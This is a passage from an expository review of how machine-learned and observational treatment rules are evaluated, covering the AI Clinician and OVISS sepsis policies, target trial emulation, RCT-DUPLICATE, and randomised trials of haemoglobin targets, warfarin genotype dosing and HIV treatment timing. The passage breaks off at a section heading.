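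Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a policy from the same Boston database as the AI Clinician, also with 750 states and 25 treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors of the paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which appeared some months before their own. Out of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received care that matched the policy throughout. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of choosing doctors' most common treatment in each state matched the care of only 167 patients. The count of 25 is not for the AI Clinician's own policy, but the data and design were so similar that the AI Clinician's estimate probably had the same weakness.

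They also found that the recommendations depended on the random starting points used for clustering. When they repeated the clustering from new starting points with 100 states, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. The AI Clinician's developers chose the best-scoring of 500 policies, but a good score does not show whether the other 499 would have treated the same patient similarly.

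### How the other objections fare

Jeter and colleagues objected that four hours is too long a step for drugs that act almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, recover on a vasopressor and look normal on average. A program might then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The paper is open to this error because the researchers averaged repeated measurements within each step but recorded the highest vasopressor dose. In their reply, the researchers accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

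Gottesman and colleagues described a related danger in their own learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, looked better by comparison. The AI Clinician's developers had guarded against this by excluding rare transitions, and they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions had matched the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the policy recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen at most 5% of the time.

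Other criticisms were weaker. Jeter and colleagues showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version of the system recommended nothing. But they had built that version with one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and vasopressors, so it was a different model from the original. They also calculated that 83.5% of patients in the outside hospitals had sepsis, which would cast doubt on the data. The developers pointed out that this calculation left out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection, and put the rate at about 10%.

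The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to be rewarded for restoring blood pressure. The developers replied that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term have sometimes led to worse survival. That is a good reason to score survival alone, although the program then gets only one piece of feedback for an entire hospital stay.

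Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the evaluation methods more widely, with 17,550 evaluations on sepsis patients from the Boston database. They included policies that no doctor would defend, such as random doses or the maximum dose for everyone. Under a reward based on a standard early-warning score, the doctors' care scored −4.39, where higher is better. Weighted importance sampling gave random dosing a score of −3.84, and a doubly robust estimator gave maximum doses for everyone −0.19. The same estimator gave −0.36 to a network trained to imitate the doctors, which should have scored about as well as they did.

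When Luo and colleagues rewarded only survival or death, as the AI Clinician's developers had, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones. But even after they recalibrated the estimated treatment probabilities, some naive policies outscored the doctors under every reward. They did not rescore the AI Clinician's own policy, so they did not show that it would harm patients. Still, if an evaluation method can rank random dosing above intensive-care doctors, a high score from it is weak evidence that a policy would help.

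### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked a much narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In this study, called OVISS, the program decided each hour whether to start vasopressin, but it could not change any dose.

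The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals in three external datasets. In the external datasets, the rule differed from practice mainly in how many patients it would treat.

| External patients | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
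| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at start (0–24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Median blood lactate at start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Under weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 held-back California patients, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129), an interval too wide to show whether the rule or the doctors did better. The main result came from a regression that compared hours in which care matched the rule with hours in which it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91) and much lower odds of needing a kidney machine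 (0.47), but not with a difference in the need for a ventilator.

The result was sensitive to choices with no obviously right option. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every component of the reward equal weight. When they discounted future rewards slightly more, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

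The original reward combined survival with short-term signs of recovery. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website for intensive-care doctors, lists a penalty of 20 points for death, a gain of one point for each hour survived, and points for improvements such as falling lactate. Counting only the points for death and hours survived, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same 24 points as one who dies there after 44 hours. The AI Clinician's developers had avoided choosing such weights by scoring only survival.

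### Checks for hidden confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two falsification tests to look for effects where none should exist. In one, matching the rule did not predict death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). In the other, they replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one, which started vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began, and found no clear association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30).

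The odd-and-even test can expose errors in how the analysis handles time, but it is a weak check for confounding by severity. Sicker patients are more likely to die, but their deaths are no more likely to fall in odd-numbered hours than in even ones, so the analysis could pass this test even if hidden severity had produced the entire main result. The arbitrary rule is a more useful check. If any rule that called for early vasopressin had appeared to save lives, the learned rule's success would have meant little. Still, starting vasopressin at two hours might itself help or harm patients, so nobody knows whether the arbitrary rule's true effect is zero.

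The study's E-value was 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both matching the rule and death, by a risk ratio of 1.46 each, could therefore explain the whole association. This figure is consistent with the usual conversion for common outcomes, which uses the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. Applying the same conversion to 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, gives an E-value of about 1.27, so a hidden factor of that modest strength could remove statistical significance.

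The study's records left out some plausible confounders, including the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control, for instance by draining an abscess. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, also list the choice of antibiotics and the results of bacterial cultures as missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care, which could improve survival in other ways.

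### Why agreement with a rule is not a test of it

Tests of the AI Clinician had found a similar pattern. In the outside hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and it rose the further doses were above or below them. Doctors decided whose care would match the rule, and they had reasons for their decisions, so neither result is equivalent to a trial comparing patients treated by the rule with patients who were not.

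In the invented hospital from the first section, patients whose care matched the rule "treat nobody" were about half as likely to die as the others, yet adopting that rule would raise mortality. The same comparison makes the rule "treat everyone" look harmful, although it would save lives.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing in real sepsis records. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. The graph for their learned policy was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, as it was for the AI Clinician. The graphs for random dosing and for no treatment were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Doctors gave large doses to the sickest patients, and most of the possible recommendations were small, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those who were already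 likely to die.

OVISS is better protected, because Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded severity at each hour. The Bottom Line points out that doctors' decisions often differed from the rule, so the few that matched it could receive very large weights in this adjustment. The researchers capped the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. One question in the review is how many weights needed capping.

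Even with perfect adjustment, comparing patients whose care matched the rule with those whose care did not doesn't measure the effect of adopting the rule, because doctors already follow it some of the time. In the invented hospital, the adjusted odds ratio for death with the drug compared to without it is 0.76, but the odds ratio for adopting "treat everyone" in place of current practice is only 0.92. The 0.81 in OVISS also compares matching with non-matching care, so it does not directly estimate the reduction from using the model to guide treatment, although Murray and colleagues describe it as that projected reduction.

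### The randomised trials of vasopressin

Researchers had already tested vasopressin in randomised trials, including two large ones, VASST and VANISH. According to The Bottom Line, the earlier trials did not show a significant reduction in mortality. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and related drugs, and rate the certainty of that evidence as low. The interval is consistent with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

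These trials tested the drug, not the OVISS rule, which might do better by choosing patients and timing well. But the rule treats 87% of patients, so if the trial patients were similar, most of any gain would have to come from starting the drug at the right time. VASST provides some support for this idea, because patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, although the difference between subgroups could easily have been chance (P = 0.10). Murray and colleagues consider the benefit in OVISS larger than expected from the earlier evidence and advise caution.

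A trial comparing the learned rule with current practice should also include a simple rule, because hospitals would not need the software if the simple rule did as well. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their learned rule with three simple rules, all of which did worse. One of them started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, nearly twice the median dose at which doctors started it. Murray and colleagues suggest earlier triggers, such as a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours from the onset of shock.

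### Hard cases and the doctors who decide them

Good average performance can also hide failures in the patients for whom doctors most want help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newer system for choosing fluids and vasopressors on 6,928 patients it had not learned from. Overall, it scored 2.97 points above the doctors (1.22 to 4.61) and agreed with them on 68% of fluid decisions and 91% of vasopressor decisions. Among patients with a wide range of reasonable treatments, it scored 1.43 points below the doctors. That deficit alone could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. Severity of illness did not explain the drop, since the system did about as well in very ill patients as in everyone else.

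The researchers then tested what doctors would do with such imperfect advice. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, because nobody can know how a treatment would have affected an individual patient with sepsis (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Physicians saw advice in one of three forms, and each also decided one case without advice.

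| What the physicians saw | Decisions rated optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over unaided decisions. Showing physicians a single recommendation came closest (P = 0.077), even though the recommendations were worse than the physicians' own choices. Physicians who saw a recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it.

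However, the physicians had trouble telling good advice from bad. Recommending a treatment raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8% to 27%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the system wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the good results with single recommendations to physicians adapting the advice. When the recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the next dose level, and those choices were usually better than more distant ones. Some physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the move towards neighbouring treatments under poor advice could have been chance (P = 0.09), and neighbouring treatments may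 have been the best ones in those cases anyway.

The experiment shows that the quality of a policy's recommendations does not determine the quality of the decisions doctors make with it. Past records could not have revealed the difference, because the doctors in them had not seen the policy's advice. But the physicians in the experiment were deciding written cases, in under two minutes on average, and no patient's outcome depended on their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician's own suggestions, also with scenarios, 24 of them drawn from the Boston records.

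### How far these policies have come

When the AI Clinician appeared, its developers planned to try it in British hospitals. The trade-press report *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* quotes one of them as saying they were "seeking to commercialise". Replying to critics a few months later, they described it as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later analysed the hazards it might create, as groundwork for clinical use and regulatory approval.

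One cautious step towards clinical use is shadow mode, in which software processes the data of current patients but clinicians do not see its recommendations. Shadow mode can uncover problems that do not show up in tidy historical records. For instance, the AI Clinician's developers acknowledged that their model had used some laboratory results before doctors at the time would have received them, and a live system would not have those results yet. Because the recommendations do not affect anyone's care, shadow mode cannot show whether they help.

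No published evidence yet shows that these policies benefit patients. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that existing evaluations had either studied the recommendations in isolation or measured whether clinicians accepted them, regardless of the recommendations' quality. They thought it unclear whether using such systems would improve decisions in practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, advises treating most of these systems' outputs as hypotheses and calls for prospective evaluation before anyone uses them to guide treatment.

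The studies described here would give a regulator estimates from past records and experiments on written cases, but no comparison of patients treated with and without the policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their rule would need randomised trials before bedside use. The FDA might well have to review software that applied the rule, but an intensive care unit could start vasopressin earlier by changing its own protocol.

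## Observational rules later tested in randomised trials

Researchers have often run randomised trials on questions already studied with records, which shows how well conclusions from records hold up. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) drew on 29 reviews that compared observational studies of drugs with randomised trials. On average the two kinds of study nearly agreed, with a median ratio of 0.92 between their effect estimates. But the difference was extreme, by the review's definition, in 43% of individual comparisons, and 18% showed statistically significant differences in opposite directions.

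Good agreement on average between observational studies and trials gives a committee little assurance about any one rule. Some of the disagreements, though, arose only because the observational study and the trial covered different patients or addressed different questions. Others came from avoidable design mistakes.

### Writing the trial's protocol first

Target trial emulation is a way to avoid design-related biases. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes two steps. The analyst first designs the randomised trial that would answer the question, using only variables in the records, and then maps each part of the trial's protocol onto the records. The table shows this mapping for an invented trial of when to start vasopressin, the decision studied in OVISS.

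| Part of the protocol | In the randomised trial | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in septic shock who take norepinephrine but not yet vasopressin | The same, using only what doctors had recorded by that moment |
| Strategies | Start vasopressin within two hours, or only if the norepinephrine dose passes 0.25 µg/kg/min | The same |
| Assignment | A coin toss decides | Doctors decided, so the analyst adjusts for their recorded reasons |
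| Time zero | The moment of randomisation | The moment the patient first becomes eligible |
| Outcome | Death within 28 days | The same, if the records capture deaths after discharge |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned | Compare patients under each strategy, with the adjustment |

Time zero is the row that analysts most often get wrong. In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, receives a treatment assignment and enters follow-up at the same moment, but in observational records these events can happen at different times without anyone noticing.

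Suppose 1,000 patients enter hospital and 100 die in the first week. On day eight, doctors give half of the 900 survivors a drug that does nothing, and 10% of each half later die. An analyst who counts deaths from admission and groups patients by whether they ever got the drug finds 45 deaths among 450 treated patients (10%) and 145 among 550 untreated ones (26%). The drug appears to cut mortality by more than 60%, but only because patients had to survive the first week to get it, so all 100 early deaths count as untreated. Epidemiologists call that week immortal time, because no treated patient could have died during it. If follow-up starts on day eight for both groups, mortality is 10% in each.

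Errors in timing can reverse a result. The IDEAL trial compared early and late starts of dialysis. A Swedish registry study that emulated it, described in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. (A hazard ratio compares how fast an event occurs in two groups, and 1 means no difference.) Conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* gives a dental example in which a flawed analysis began follow-up when patients learned they had high blood pressure instead of when they started treatment. That analysis and another flawed one gave opposite answers from essentially the same data.

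A related mistake is to compare people who have already taken a drug for years with non-users. Those it harmed early have died or stopped taking it, so those who remain look healthy. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (2026) lists this mistake among the avoidable flaws behind many old conflicts between observational studies and trials.

Treatment rules pose a further problem because a patient's care at time zero is usually consistent with several of them. Someone in the first hour of shock who has not received vasopressin could be following either strategy in the table. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes a solution called clone-censor-weight. The analyst copies each patient into both arms, drops a copy when the patient's treatment departs from that arm's strategy, and gives more weight to the remaining copies that resemble those dropped. The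 weights are based on the probability of continuing to follow the strategy, and, as in importance sampling, a few can grow very large.

An emulation of the vasopressin trial would still be as exposed as OVISS to hidden confounding.

### RCT-DUPLICATE

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the method by emulating a planned series of 32 randomised drug trials, 30 finished and two still running, in three databases of US insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). The team registered every protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments. It then matched patients on the propensity score, an estimate of each patient's probability of getting the treatment, aiming to balance more than 100 recorded characteristics.

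Matching patients brought the estimate from insurance claims much closer to the result of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug. The trial's hazard ratio for serious cardiovascular events was 0.87. The estimate from claims was 0.57 before matching, which would have implied a much larger benefit, and 0.82 after matching.

The team fixed three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance. The first asks whether the trial and the emulation reach the same conclusion about statistical significance, with partial credit if the emulation meets the trial's standard for showing that one drug is no worse than another. The second asks whether the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. The third divides the difference between the estimates by its standard error,

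z = (θ_trial − θ_records) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_records),

where θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ² its variance, and counts agreement if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For LEADER, z is 0.90. For PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80 that the claims put at 1.02, z is −3.42, and the pair fails all three tests.

| Agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 close emulations | 16 looser emulations |
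|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effect estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| z between −1.96 and 1.96 | 75% | 88% | 69% |

An emulation counted as close if the claims could reproduce the comparison and the outcome reasonably well and the trial had none of four features: treatment that started in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; withdrawal of patients' existing medicine at randomisation; selection that favoured patients who had already responded to one of the treatments; or a drug effect that was slow to appear. A loose emulation can give the opposite result to the trial, as happened with IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.90) and the emulation's was 1.13 (1.04 to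 1.23), both statistically significant. Patients had to give up their usual inhalers on entering the trial, which can itself cause flare-ups and has no equivalent in ordinary care.

*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* reanalysed 29 of the pairs. Three of the features (starting in hospital, stopping existing treatment and delayed effects) accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement. That is encouraging, since an analyst can see such features in a protocol before knowing any result. But Wang and Schneeweiss defined closeness after the fact, and the correlation across all the pairs is sensitive to outliers, ranging from 0.44 to 0.86 when one or two were removed.

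The two trials still running offered the fairest test, because nobody could tune the emulation to a known answer. Both emulations agreed with their trials on all three measures. For CAROLINA, the hazard ratio was 0.98 in the trial and 0.91 in the emulation from claims data. PRONOUNCE was an easy test to pass because its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, which includes both a large benefit and a near-tripling of risk.

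The team also checked 35 control outcomes, for which the effect of treatment was already known, and got the expected result for 83%. Of the six emulations with a failed control, five still agreed strongly with their trials. In this sample, a failed control was therefore a poor guide to whether the main result was wrong.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The team chose trials whose patients, treatments, outcomes and main confounders it could find in the claims, and most of the trials compared one drug with another, or with placebo, from a single starting point. RCT-DUPLICATE is therefore better evidence about drugs than about rules for using them. Eleven of the trials involved a loading dose or adjusted the dose over time. Very few patients in ordinary care had followed those schedules, so the team compared people starting each drug and assumed their doctors had dosed them properly.

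### A wider sample in 2026

Wang and colleagues collected every published emulation of a named trial that they could find, which gave 106 emulation-trial pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between the emulation and trial estimates was 0.58, well below the 0.82 in RCT-DUPLICATE, but it rose to 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. The estimates were within 20% of the trial's in 59% of pairs. Across all pairs the emulations were not biased in either direction, but those based on insurance claims gave ratios about 11% lower than the trials did, which made the treatment look better.

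They conclude that disagreements come mainly from failure to match the trial's design, not from an inherent weakness of observational analysis. Their figures only partly support this. Closer emulations agreed better, but the final statistical model of design features explained about 10% of the variation in agreement. The rest could be due to chance, hidden confounding or differences that nobody coded.

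Nearly all of these analysts also knew the trial's result before they began, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 16 cases in which the study of routine data came out before the trial. Those studies markedly overestimated treatment effects. They mostly predate the emulation method, so the comparison is not quite fair, but a learned treatment rule also comes before there is a trial to check it against.

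### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys release too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells, so patients become anaemic. In 1989 the FDA approved a synthetic version, the first of the erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), because it raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, enough to reduce the need for blood transfusions. Doctors still had to decide how high to raise haemoglobin. A haemoglobin target is a simple dynamic treatment regime, in which the doctor measures the level every few weeks and gives more of the drug if it is below target and less if it is above.

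Patient records supported aiming for a high haemoglobin level. According to the FDA's *Reassessment of the Risks of Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESAs)* (2007), patients who kept their haemoglobin above 11 grams per decilitre (g/dL) lived longer than those with lower levels. Deaths among US dialysis patients had also started to fall at about the time Epogen was introduced, and small clinical studies suggested that restoring a normal haemoglobin level would protect the heart. Three large trials then randomised patients to higher or lower targets. Their results, shown below, are from the drug's current label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Epogen (2024).

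| | Normal Hematocrit | CHOIR | TREAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1996 | 2003–2006 | 2004–2009 |
| Patients | 1,265 on dialysis, with heart disease | 1,432 not on dialysis | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis |
| Targets (g/dL) | 14 or 10 | 13.5 or 11.3 | 13, or placebo with treatment below 9 |
| Median level reached | 12.6 or 10.3 | 13.0 or 11.4 | 12.5 or 10.6 |
| Main outcome, hazard ratio for higher target | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.56) | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) |
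| Most notable harm | Death, 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54) | Death, 1.48 (0.97 to 2.27) | Stroke, 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68) |

The main outcome was death or a heart attack in the first trial, and death or a broader set of cardiovascular events in the others. The first two trials stopped early. In Normal Hematocrit, 35% of patients with the higher target died, compared with 29% of those with the lower target. *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia* (2012) pooled 18 trials with 9,859 patients and found a risk ratio for death of 1.10 (1.00 to 1.21). TREAT contributed more than half the weight in that estimate.

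*Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in oncology* notes that the old association persisted within both Normal Hematocrit and CHOIR: patients who reached higher haemoglobin levels had better outcomes, whichever target they had been given. Yet the patients assigned to the higher target did worse. Randomisation determined the target, but whether a patient reached it depended partly on health, since people with inflammation or heart disease tend to respond poorly to the drug. An analyst who had the charts from CHOIR but not the assignments could have concluded that doctors should aim for 13.5.

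It is less clear why the higher target did harm. Patients who respond poorly get larger doses, and the doses themselves may be dangerous. The FDA's analysts thought that a poor response predicted cardiovascular events better than the dose did, but they warned that nobody had planned these comparisons in advance.

### How the FDA changed the target

The FDA added the Normal Hematocrit result to the label in 1996. It responded more strongly only after CHOIR, issuing a public advisory in November 2006 and adding a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, in March 2007. In the new label, the agency told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions and warned of deaths when they targeted levels above 12 g/dL. It also deleted the recommended target range because it had no data showing that any particular level below 12 was safe.

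The manufacturers asked for a target of 11 to 12 g/dL. They took the upper limit from the trials but justified the lower limit by the observational link between haemoglobin and both survival and quality of life. In its briefing for the advisory committee that September, the FDA described a haemoglobin goal as "a form of a claim" that reaching the goal benefits patients. Such a claim needs substantial evidence, the same standard that applies to the drug itself, and no randomised trial had shown a benefit from reaching any specific level. The manufacturers conceded that the observational analyses were not definitive, because of "uncontrolled bias".

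In November the FDA (2007) announced a new boxed warning with an instruction to keep haemoglobin between 10 and 12 g/dL, and the range was still in the FDA's *Epogen (Epoetin alfa) for Injection* (2008). The FDA said the revisions were consistent with its committees' advice. The lower targets in Normal Hematocrit and CHOIR both fall within the range, so it kept patients near the levels targeted in the arms that had done better. But no trial had shown that treating to 10–12 g/dL was better than giving just enough of the drug to avoid transfusions.

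The same revision removed most of the label's claims about quality of life. Those claims were based on a 1980s study that had no comparison group. Patients knew they were getting the drug, and the analysis covered only those who had reached the target.

After TREAT, the FDA (2011) recommended more conservative dosing. The Hospitalist's *FDA Tightens ESA Dosing Recommendations for CKD Anemia* reported that the agency had dropped the haemoglobin range of 10–12 g/dL and set ceilings of 10 or 11 g/dL, depending on whether the patient was on dialysis. The label now warns that no trial has found a target, dose or dosing strategy free of the added risks, but it still contains a fairly detailed rule. For adults on dialysis, doctors start treatment when haemoglobin is below 10 g/dL. They cut the dose by at least a quarter if haemoglobin rises by more than 1 g/dL in two weeks, raise it by a quarter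 if the response is too small after four weeks, and reduce or interrupt treatment as haemoglobin approaches 11 g/dL.

### Could better methods have found the harm?

Birnie, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients*, revisited the question by emulating a target trial with records of 8,628 British dialysis patients treated between 2004 and 2016. They excluded patients who were clearly resistant to the drug and compared three target ranges over eight months using clone-censor-weight. Raising the target from 9.5–11.5 to 10.5–12.5 g/dL made no clear difference to mortality (hazard ratio 0.92, 0.75 to 1.12). Raising it to 12.5–14.5 gave a hazard ratio of 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54), close to the 1.27 in the Normal Hematocrit trial, though the interval includes 1.

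Weighting moved the estimate from 0.95 to 1.20, but this apparent success depends heavily on how the analysts handled the largest weights. With no cap, the estimate was too unstable to report. Capping the top 1% of weights gives 1.20, capping the top 5% gives 1.11, and capping the top 10% gives 1.03, because each tighter cap lets more of the original confounding back in. By the eighth month only 667 patients, or 8%, were still following the highest target. British doctors rarely aimed that high, partly because of the trials. An analyst who did not know about Normal Hematocrit would have had no strong reason to prefer 1.20 to 1.03.

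### Warfarin doses from genes

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, and the right dose differs several-fold between patients. In 2009 the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium published a formula for predicting the dose, based on about 5,000 patients in nine countries who were on stable doses. The formula is a linear regression that predicts the square root of the weekly dose from inputs including age, height, weight, race, some interacting drugs and variants of two genes. One gene affects how quickly the body clears warfarin, and the other affects how sensitive the body is to it. The consortium tested the formula on patients whose data were not used to fit it. Among those who needed low doses, it predicted a dose within 20% of the actual one for 49%, compared with 33% for a version without the genetic inputs. Among those who needed high doses, the figures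 were 25% and 7%.

Patient records are much better suited to learning warfarin doses than to learning how to treat sepsis. Doctors adjust warfarin until a clotting test falls in the right range, so each patient's chart eventually contains the correct dose, and the formula only has to predict it. An accurate prediction does not show that patients do better if doctors start with that dose. Two trials published in 2013 tested this by measuring the percentage of time that patients' clotting tests were in range, and their results differed.

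| | COAG | EU-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,015 in the United States, about a quarter of them Black | 455 in Britain and Sweden, nearly all white |
| Comparison | A formula using clinical facts but no genes | Standard starting doses |
| Follow-up | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Time in range with genetic dosing | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Time in range without it | 45.4% | 60.3% |

The choice of comparison explains part of the conflict. EU-PACT compared a genetic formula with ordinary practice, so its result included any benefit from using a formula at all. COAG gave both groups a formula, which isolated the contribution of the genes. Ancestry also mattered. Black patients in COAG spent less time in the therapeutic range with genetic dosing (35%) than without it (44%), and the formula had left out gene variants that affect warfarin doses mainly in people of African descent. In 2017 a larger trial,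 GIFT, compared the same two approaches as COAG in older patients having hip or knee replacements, most of them white. Bleeding, clotting, an excessively high INR or death occurred in 10.8% of patients with genetic dosing and 14.7% without it.

US agencies had acted before any of these results. The FDA added genetic information to warfarin's label in 2007 and a table of expected doses by genotype in 2010, but did not require genetic testing. Medicare, the federal insurer for older people, found too little evidence in 2009 that testing improved health, and agreed to pay for it only within randomised trials. The two decisions are compatible because genotype predicts dose, but that does not establish that using it to choose doses improves health.

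### When to start HIV treatment

HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells. For years doctors delayed treatment until a patient's CD4 count fell below a threshold, because the drugs had serious side effects. In 2011 the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, which pooled cohorts from Europe and the United States, emulated a trial of three thresholds. Waiting until the count fell to 350 cells per microlitre, instead of starting at 500, raised the rate of AIDS or death by 38% (23% to 56%) but made no apparent difference to deaths alone (hazard ratio 1.01, 0.84 to 1.22). Two years earlier, a North American group had estimated that a similar delay raised the risk of death by 69%.

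In 2015 the START trial showed that people with CD4 counts above 500 do better if they start treatment immediately than if they wait until their count falls to 350. Among the 4,685 people randomised, serious illness or death occurred in 42 who were treated immediately and 96 who waited, a hazard ratio of 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62). The observational studies had estimated an effect in the same direction. They had disagreed about mortality, and START had too few deaths to resolve this (12 with immediate treatment and 21 with delayed treatment). Later that year the World Health Organization recommended treatment at any CD4 count.

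Records had advantages here that they lacked for haemoglobin. The CD4 count was the main reason doctors started or delayed treatment, and clinics recorded it routinely. Doctors also disagreed about the threshold, so the records included many similar patients treated under each rule.

### Trials of machine-learned dosing

Randomised tests of learned dosing policies are much rarer. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI, so at most five tested a learned dosing policy. In eight of the ten, some aspect of care improved, such as how closely staff followed a protocol, but few showed a benefit to patients. The two that reported lower mortality tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system,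 which identify patients at risk and do not choose doses.

Outside intensive care, researchers have run small trials of dosing software. A 2014 trial randomised 62 dialysis patients with anaemia to ESA doses from a program that modelled each patient's response or from a standard protocol. Haemoglobin was between 10 and 12 g/dL in 72% of readings with the program and 62% with the protocol. A 2020 trial randomised 108 young people with type 1 diabetes to insulin adjustments from an automated system or from specialist physicians. After six months, glucose was in range about half the time in both groups, which met the trial's standard for showing that the software was no worse.

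Unlike the sepsis policies, neither program came from offline reinforcement learning. Both trials used a laboratory value to judge dosing and were far too small to detect a difference in deaths. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, treatment to a higher target also raised patients' haemoglobin, but more of them died than in the lower-target group.

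## Trials that randomise repeatedly or adapt as they run

Researchers can test a dynamic treatment regime directly by randomising patients at each decision point, in a design called a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART. A patient's next treatment depends on how that patient has fared, but the protocol can stay the same throughout. SMARTs are easy to confuse with adaptive trials, in which investigators change the trial itself as results come in, so that earlier patients' results affect what happens to new ones. Some trials do both, including I-SPY2, the breast cancer trial described in the first section.

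### A SMART with two stages

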